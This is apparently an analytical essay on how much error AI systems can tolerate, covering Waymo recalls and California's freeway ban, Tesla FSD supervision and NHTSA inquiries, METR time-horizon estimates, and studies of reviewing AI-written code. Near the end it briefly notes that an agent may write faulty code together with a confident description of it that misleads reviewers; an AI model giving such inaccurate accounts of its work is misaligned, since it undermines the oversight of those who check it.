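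On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to the report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

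Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of which it owned, so the recall amounted to a software update. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had covered the whole fleet by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Unlike a lesson learned by one human driver, the update changed every car in the fleet within two weeks.

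The update did not solve the problem. In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and in November another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips elsewhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

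The ban does not contradict the low crash rates, because both Waymo's comparison and the insurance institute's leave out freeways. It also does not show how often the cars failed. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The thirteen entries in the recall report occurred over 38 days, which would be one for every 29,000 passages. But the 10,000 figure covers all roads, and probably only a small share of those passages were on freeways, so the failure rate there must have been higher.

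The freeway service also offers some evidence that low error tolerance explains driving's slow progress. Waymo used the same cars and much of the same software on freeways as on city streets, but each error could do more harm. If freeway driving is easier most of the time, the five-year wait suggests that the harm from rare failures delayed the service. But the cars also lacked an ability they needed, since they failed to recognise closed lanes.

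Waymo itself introduced the error behind an earlier recall, in a software release that it deployed widely in September 2025. The release changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on to get out of its way, because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September and identified the cause in October. It installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

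The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by December. More happened after the software correction, including the one on 12 January. That pass had a different immediate cause, the agent's wrong answer, so it isn't evidence that the correction failed. It does show that an error can still happen after one of its causes is removed.

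Waymo can also respond by avoiding a situation. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, the company stopped operating its cars at times and places with a high risk of such flooding, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent solution. In May, several of its cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused service there.

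In all of these cases Waymo learned from errors that its tests had missed and that then happened on public roads. It could learn this way partly because most of the errors led to no collision. The spare room that protects human drivers also protected the robotaxis. There may be nobody in the path of a car that enters a construction zone, but Waymo cannot count on that.

### Why the bar sits above the human record

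*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that Waymo's cars "are safer than human drivers" on a limited scale. Yet California took Waymo off its freeways over incidents in which the company reported no injuries or collisions near Burlingame.

The public's harsher judgement of machines is part of the explanation. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. But the Cruise case involved more than the crash, because Cruise also failed to report it fully to regulators.

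Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has drawn a similar distinction. Baron reports that she called the technology "not perfection" and said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. This was an executive's prediction, and the public might react differently.

Supporters of robotaxis complain that the public expects the cars to be flawless, and argue that more people would die while waiting for perfect cars. Waymo cites modelling in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The Austin school-bus incident lends the complaint some support. Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, five of them ordinary passenger cars, but federal investigators opened a case because of the sixth, a Waymo.

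There are still good reasons to investigate the sixth. The five other drivers made separate decisions, while thousands of Waymo cars run the same software and may repeat the same mistake, roughly as the seven cars that entered a construction zone on 18 May did. An update can also introduce a fault, as one did in September 2025, so a good record under one version does not guarantee that the next is safe. If a regulator waits for the crash rate to rise, every car in the fleet may have the fault in the meantime.

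The human average is also an undemanding standard in one respect, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a car "safe". In some of its tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It has no equivalent comparison for crashes on the road, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

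Before California lifts the freeway ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The condition does not mention the human crash rate, and a low average crash rate would not satisfy it if the cars still drove into closed lanes. The DMV has asked for evidence that Waymo has corrected particular errors, not for a perfect record. The company's June update shows how hard it can be to establish that an error has been corrected before the cars return to the road.

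## Tesla's supervised driving, where a person corrects the car

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does much the same job as Waymo's software on city streets and highways, but a driver supervises it and can catch its errors. Comparing FSD with a robotaxi therefore comes closest to a controlled test of error tolerance. The comparison is inexact because Tesla relies on cameras alone and lets owners use FSD almost anywhere, while Waymo's cars carry more kinds of sensor and stay within areas the company has chosen.

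### Selling an unfinished system

Supervision let Tesla release imperfect software to customers years before it offered robotaxi rides. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers crashes from 2018 onward that involved Autopilot, an older and simpler system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. By August 2022, NHTSA also had 15 crashes on file that involved a test version of FSD. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reported that NHTSA put the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles in October 2026. By comparison, the agency's largest inquiry into FSD covers about 3.2 million cars.

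Fewer people than that use FSD regularly, because the larger figure includes cars whose owners may no longer pay the $99 monthly subscription. Even so, the contrast supports the claim that low error tolerance raises the standard a system must meet before release. Tesla is working on the same task in both cases, and it says that its robotaxis and the latest version of FSD share the component that interprets camera images. The person at the wheel probably accounts for much of the difference in numbers, although a robotaxi service also needs permits, remote staff and vehicles that somebody has to pay for.

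Self-driving software can make more errors and still break even if a driver supervises it. Suppose the driver values the convenience of FSD at 10 cents a mile, roughly the subscription price for someone who drives 1,000 miles a month. At $14.2 million per death, the break-even formula would allow one death per 142 million miles beyond those human drivers already cause. Software driving alone could make only one extra fatal error in that distance. If the driver catches 99% of the errors that would otherwise kill someone, the software can make one every 1.4 million miles. The driver has then supplied two nines of reliability, compared with one for a driver who catches 90%. Code review likewise raises the error rate that is tolerable in AI coding assistants.

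Tesla's published safety record measures the driver and the software together. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reported that the company counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged over 12 months. That is about nine times the distance Tesla gives for the average American driver, 660,000 miles, but only three times the 2.0 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may avoid using it on difficult roads.

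Nobody outside Tesla has audited these figures. Senator Markey's office argued in a letter to NHTSA that they may miss some of the worst crashes, because a car whose communications equipment is destroyed sends Tesla no data. The figures also leave out every collision that the driver prevented, so they cannot show how FSD would perform without a driver supervising it.

### A few seconds to take over

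Someone supervising a car has seconds to catch a mistake, while someone reviewing code can usually take an hour. The most detailed evidence on how supervisors fail comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, closed in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because data was lacking, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

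For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Most of these drivers had enough time to act. Yet where the car recorded the driver's response, 82% had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers were passing the checks that Tesla used at the time to monitor their attention.

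An earlier NHTSA analysis of 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes had similar results. It found that the scene would have been visible for eight seconds on average, and that Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Fortune (2022) reported that in many cases the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action, so hands on the wheel are evidently a poor sign that someone is watching the road.

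These crash files can't show what share of the car's errors drivers catch, because they omit every occasion on which a driver took over in time. They do suggest that supervisors miss slow, visible hazards as well as sudden ones. Most crashes in the 100-Car study also followed a glance away from the road, although an ordinary driver who looks away usually knows that the car isn't steering itself.

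Taking over can itself cause a crash. NHTSA closely examined 55 of the cases in which the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why investigators need the car's data as well as the driver's account. A Tesla left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing someone inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that he had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

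On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Public records often don't settle whether FSD was on. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, drew on federal filings from which the authorities had redacted details.

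### Better software, less attentive drivers

People tend to become less vigilant when a machine handles routine work well, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. A driver who has to correct the car every few miles has a reason to keep watching. After months without a correction, the same driver may start looking at a phone, even though the remaining errors can be just as dangerous.

Better software can therefore lower the catch rate. In the break-even formula, the rate of escaped errors is p(1 − d). If the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of these errors, one escapes every 100,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times as reliable but the driver catches only 90%, one error still escapes every 100,000 miles. If the catch rate drops to 80%, one escapes every 50,000 miles, and the better software has made the car more dangerous. These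 numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real catch rate for FSD.

Drivers cannot learn from their own experience whether it is safe to look away. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 500 years to cover the 6 million miles that Tesla reports between major collisions. Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, wrote that the improvement in the new version 15 of FSD is hard to notice on a single drive and appears only over millions of miles.

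Carmakers can partly offset complacency by monitoring the driver. Tesla's release notes for version 15, which Teslarati reproduced in *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe attention monitoring that works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. Tesla also made the monitoring less strict for drivers who choose the higher-speed settings, where they have less time to correct a mistake.

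NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak monitoring and capable system had together created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the software could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the fix worked.

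### The regulator's inquiries into FSD

NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether a defect might exist. It moves to an engineering analysis if the evidence suggests the problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In March 2026, the agency moved its inquiry into FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis. That stage typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

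The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. A system that does not detect its own failure gives its supervisor little help, just as Waymo's remote staff could not help cars that failed to detect a closed lane.

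In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they had to intervene. It asked why Tesla had changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked about public statements, including Elon Musk's reply to a driver who asked whether he could text while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

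In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. The agency is investigating whether such manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" by happening too suddenly to correct. Some cars stopped at a red light and then drove on while it was still red, and a driver who has just seen the car stop correctly has little reason to be ready for that.

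By December 2025 NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 13 April to supply part of its answers. The agency has also asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which anyone outside Tesla would need to turn these counts into a rate. The counts may also be incomplete. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of why Tesla had filed crash reports late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault, which it said it had fixed.

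### METR's comparison of driving with other tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the pace of progress in supervised driving with that in programming and reasoning. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which METR published in July 2025, estimates 50% time horizons from existing data. For most tests, the researchers fitted a curve to show how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer.

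The researchers treated Tesla differently, using the mean distance between disengagements from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines driver surveys with data from two outside apps. They left out software versions with few miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. They converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

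One more step turned the mean time between disengagements into a 50% horizon. If failures come at a constant rate and the mean time between them is m, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m). Setting this to one half gives

t = m ln 2 ≈ 0.693m.

For example, if a car averages 100 miles between disengagements and half of those miles are in the city, it drives for two and a half hours between disengagements, so its 50% horizon is about 1 hour 44 minutes.

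METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, AI systems had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. Progress in driving was still exponential, and METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

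A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by about 50% in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. If the failure rate is constant, the horizon is proportional to the time between failures, so a tenfold increase in the horizon adds a nine of reliability. Each nine would take five and a half years at Tesla's pace, and between seven and 20 months at the pace of the software and reasoning tests. Karpathy remembered faster progress at Tesla, but he did not specify which failures he was counting.

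The driving estimate is rough. METR warns that people may use FSD only where they know it works, which would make the horizon look too long. Drivers who come to trust the software may also try it on harder roads, which would make its progress look slower than it is. Not every disengagement follows an error, because a driver may just want a different lane. *Cross-domain time horizon*, an informal preliminary version, gave a sixfold gain in three years, or a doubling every 14 months.

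METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo does not publish the disengagement data the method needs. The preliminary post's author mentioned claims of about 17,000 miles per disengagement, which would be a horizon of about 390 hours at 30 mph, but he did not believe them without a precise definition. One reader objected that the state of the art matters in such a comparison and Tesla does not represent it.

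The newest figure is Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate", made when it began releasing version 15 on 21 November 2026. If the baseline is version 14, which came out 13 months earlier, the rate would have improved twofold every 2.8 months, as fast as in software. But Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or specified the baseline, and only a first wave of customers had the new version. If independent data confirm the claim, supervised driving will no longer be improving slowly.

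### What slow progress under supervision implies

The wait for a usable system depends on how many nines of reliability it needs and how long each one takes. Error tolerance helps determine how many it needs. METR's trend measures how long each one takes, which does not depend on the standard for release. If driving differed from programming only in having a stricter standard, its horizon would have doubled about as quickly but had further to go. Instead, it took three to ten times as long to double, even though supervised customers put up with errors. At that pace, two more nines would take 11 years, compared with a little over two years at a doubling every four months.

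This evidence suggests that error tolerance does more to explain why self-driving cars must be so reliable than how fast they have improved. Supervised driving is an imperfect test of this, though, because it tolerates only the errors that a driver can correct in time. A program that fails during training does no harm, so developers can let it fail thousands of times, but Tesla cannot let customers' cars crash in order to learn from the crashes. Low error tolerance could therefore also have slowed learning.

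The slow pace may also have causes that have little to do with error tolerance. A reader of the preliminary post pointed out that mathematics is among the easiest long tasks to train for, since it involves only text and has known answers. METR notes that tests are easy to run and score, which makes it easy to improve AI performance on them through trial and error. It adds that researchers may prefer to build tests in areas where they expect progress soon. Driving was the only domain in the comparison that METR measured on real work instead of a test. The difference between tests and real work may therefore explain part of the gap. If so, AI could also improve more slowly at real office work than the tests suggest.

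Resources may matter too. Another reader suggested comparing the gains per dollar or per unit of computing power, which METR did not do. Tesla's cars are also limited by their onboard computer. Musk said in November 2026 that they would keep their present one and that the next generation would go into Tesla's humanoid robots. By contrast, a company that runs a language model in a data centre can move it to larger machines.

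These alternative explanations and Waymo's likely lead weaken any conclusion about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. The alternatives matter less to the evidence about how reliable a system must be before release, because Tesla did sell the public a system that it could not yet have released without a driver.

### From a time horizon to hours between failures

The constant-failure-rate formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the mean time between failures from a time horizon. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Setting e^(−t/m) to 0.8 gives t = 0.223m, so its mean time between failures would be about 14 hours. A Waymo robotaxi drives for about 26,000 hours between crashes serious enough to report to the police,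 which is roughly 1,900 times as long.

That ratio does not mean robotaxis are 1,900 times as reliable. An AI system fails one of METR's tasks when its work does not pass an automatic check. Nobody gets hurt, and in an office someone could find the fault or ask for another attempt. The closest equivalent in driving is a disengagement, or a robotaxi that stops and requests help, rather than a crash, which is an error that nobody caught in time.

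Unlike hours of driving, METR's hours measure how long a task takes skilled humans, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. Each task is also a single piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves, so METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that standard, 26,000 hours of taxi rides are a short task repeated many times, and it is doubtful that an hour of uneventful driving counts as an hour-long task.

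Failures on METR's tasks do not come at a constant rate either. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. At a constant failure rate, it would succeed on 63% of attempts at a 90-minute task and 40% of attempts at a three-hour one. METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third of tasks in this range, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its failures came mostly from particular tasks it could not do.

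METR's own curve works differently. With its average slope, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time a task's length doubles. Starting from the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, the two methods give:

| Success rate | Horizon at a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve, average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |

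METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which is closer to METR's own curve, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The bottom row helps explain why METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and such tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The results would also depend more on the choice of method and on faulty tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, a system with a 99% success rate should fail one, so a single broken task could double its apparent failure rate. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but this is an extrapolation from the similar rates at which those two have grown. Waymo's crash rate comes from tens of millions of miles of ordinary service, and a comparable figure for programming would have to come from code that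 people use.

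## AI-written code that people review before release

Programmers can check AI-written code before anyone uses it, and they can often withdraw it if it fails. A passenger in a driverless car cannot check a turn before the car makes it or undo a bad one afterward. Programming is therefore the strongest case for the view that office work tolerates more error than driving, but how much more error programming tolerates depends on which errors the checks catch.

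*Less is More* (2022), an experiment on code review, used 160 lines of Java that register new users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. When the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Suppose an AI agent had drafted this code and had also made a few ordinary mistakes.

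### What tests catch

The draft first has to pass tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. Tests would quickly catch a form that rejected every valid email address. They would probably miss the password in the log, because registration works normally and few people would think to test for it.

Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that passing a few tests is weaker evidence for an AI's code than for a person's. An hour's driving test is enough for a person because examiners know how people drive, and a few tests are enough for a human programmer's code because colleagues know what mistakes people make. An AI can make stranger mistakes, so he wants many more tests or a formal model of what the program should do.

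Experienced programmers reject much of the AI code that passes tests. METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code by running tests. According to daily.dev, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed, and the share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. To allow for inconsistent judgements, METR also had the maintainers review human-written pull requests.

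Some of the rejected code broke other parts of the program or failed at its main purpose. Other code worked but was poorly written, which makes work harder for later programmers but poses no immediate danger to users. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already found this on a smaller scale. On 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often got the main function right but fell short on tests, formatting or general quality.

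The maintainers' rejections probably overstate the problem for a working team. METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. It adds that better prompting might remove many of the faults. Still, METR's time horizons also depend on automatic checks, so they may overstate how much work an agent can do that a maintainer would accept.

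### What reviewers catch

Human reviewers find roughly half of the problems in the code they read. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. They found a median of 50% of the faults whether they started from scratch or from a draft review by ChatGPT, which on average already listed 42% of them. Those given a draft concentrated on the lines it mentioned and saved no time. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

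Security flaws are harder to notice. Of the 33 reviewers in *Less is More* who received no special instructions, one (3%) noticed the password in the log and seven (21%) noticed the use of MD5. When the researchers told another group to look for security problems, 46% noticed the password and 61% noticed MD5. Adding a checklist made little further difference. One reviewer who had missed the password explained that they were "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Because an instruction changed the catch rates this much for the same code, no single figure describes how well people review code.

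In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and someone found and fixed the other half later. The researchers chose the equal split, but the two kinds were almost equally common in the data they drew on (49.7% and 50.3%). The true catch rate could be lower than 50%, because the count leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

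The researchers then gave each original change to AI reviewers without telling them that it contained a bug. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, at a cost of about $3 per review. A model released five months earlier had managed 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the human reviewers had missed, so together they would have caught

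50% + 0.642 × 50% = 82.1%.

Yang and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 800 changes from two large private code collections at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the program beyond the changed lines to find. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, which take programmers' time and may lead them to ignore the warnings.

Yang and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that most review comments concern maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change, so much of what human reviewers find is not dangerous. In the team's own data, people were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs. Human reviewers who catch 50% of all bugs may therefore catch a smaller share of the severe ones.

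People do not review all AI-written code, either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61% received no review. The rate seems to depend largely on the project. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's went unreviewed, and a person helped review about 30% of each. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's. The comments that Duma and colleagues counted as human review included some as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

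When people discuss AI-written code in review, they may examine it more closely than code written by a colleague. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Staged release and rollback

After review, a company can release the new feature to a small share of its users and watch for failures. Suppose the new version crashes once in 10,000 registration attempts and the site handles a million attempts a day. If the company sends 1% of the traffic to the new version, it should see about one crash a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. It can then roll back to the previous version before the other 99% of users encounter the bug.

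Staged release and rollback take effect after an error has reached someone. In the break-even formula, they reduce L, the cost of an escaped error, but don't change d, the catch rate. If the damage is proportional to the number of users affected, stopping the release at 1% of users cuts a $5,000 loss to $50.

Staged release catches an error only if the error soon produces a visible symptom. A program that writes passwords to a log may set off no alarm, so the company would think it was working properly and release it to everyone. Rollback would stop the program from logging more passwords, but it could not recover any that a thief had already copied.

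### More code and less human review

AI agents can write code faster than people can review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling its engineers' output through AI. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold rise. The paper's main estimate of the gain associated with AI is smaller, at 1.46 times. This estimate compares developers with their own earlier output and removes company-wide trends.

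The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Much of the reviewing passed to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

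He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. They regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on it and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

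The merge rate is weak evidence about errors because the review process had changed. The revert rate is more informative because if the new process had let through many obviously broken changes, developers would have had to undo more of them. Even if that rate is steady, though, the number of reverts can grow with the amount of code. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer were an estimated 1.4 times as high as without AI, while total pull requests per developer were 1.8 times as high.

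Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, more than new features, which grew 2.1-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much, so they seem to have been busier in general.

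A flat revert rate is even weaker evidence about latent errors, because developers don't revert faults they haven't noticed. Suppose that 1,000 changes contain ten obvious faults, which developers revert, and five hidden ones. If the number of changes then triples, with 30 obvious faults and 60 hidden ones, the revert rate is still 1%. He et al. warn that reverts miss defects, outages and declining maintainability.

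Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan's summary, this produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

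Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output increases by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% that the researchers observed.

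Review is only part of that human work, which also includes deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. The findings still suggest a limit to the argument that programming tolerates errors. If programmers can accept an unreliable draft only because people check it, a company can safely use only as much AI-written code as those people have time to check.

### How a falling catch rate changes the tolerable failure rate

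Each check works on the errors that the earlier ones missed. If tests catch a share t of the errors and review catches a share r of the rest, the combined catch rate is

d = 1 − (1 − t)(1 − r).

If tests catch 80% of errors and reviewers catch half of the rest, together they catch 90%, the rate assumed in the earlier break-even example. The other figures also come from that example: a success is worth $100, a human review costs $20, a caught error costs $30 to deal with, and an escaped error costs $5,000. The 80% for tests is invented, and the last two rows use the AI reviewer's results on open-source code.

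| Review after the tests | Cost of review | Combined catch rate | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 50% | $20 | 90% | 12.8% |
| A hurried person who catches 25% | $20 | 85% | 9.1% |
| None, or a silent approval | $0 | 80% | 8.9% |
| An AI that catches 72% | $3 | 94% | 23.7% |
| The AI and a person, who together catch 82% | $23 | 96% | 25.0% |

When the reviewer's catch rate halves, the tolerable failure rate falls from about one task in eight to one in eleven. The review is then barely worth doing, since skipping it gives almost the same result. If output also grows, escaped errors increase by more than the table shows. With the same failure rate and 3.1 times as many changes, moving from the first row to the second would multiply escaped errors by 4.65.

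An AI reviewer could reverse this decline. At He and colleagues' company, if a human review with comments caught half the errors in a pull request and a silent approval caught none, people would have caught about 20% of all errors before the company set its goal and 10% by April 2026. Automated review spread to so many more pull requests that it would have needed to catch only about 15% of the errors in the code it reviewed to make up the difference. So the share of all errors caught may have risen while human review declined.

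Whether a person should still read the code depends mainly on how much damage an error could do if it reached the release. With the figures in the table, adding a human reviewer to the AI reviewer is worthwhile only if the drafting tool fails on more than about 20% of tasks. If an error that reaches the release costs $5 million, adding one is worthwhile when the tool fails on more than about one in 5,100 tasks.

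This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful when one AI reviews another's work. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers sometimes relied on misleading comments or descriptions of a change. An agent that misinterprets a task may write both faulty code and a confident description of it, and a reviewer built on a similar model might misinterpret the task the same way. The human reviewers who kept to the lines ChatGPT had mentioned were not independent of the AI either.

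### Errors that stay in the code

A driver who drifts within a lane usually corrects the car within seconds, and the drift has no effect on the next journey. The blogger tonyh2021 argues in *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* that errors in code accumulate. If a programmer merges a badly designed function, other parts of the program start to rely on it, and people write tests that treat its behaviour as correct. Fixing it later means changing those parts as well. Programmers can undo the original change with version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, but this can take more work than writing the feature again.

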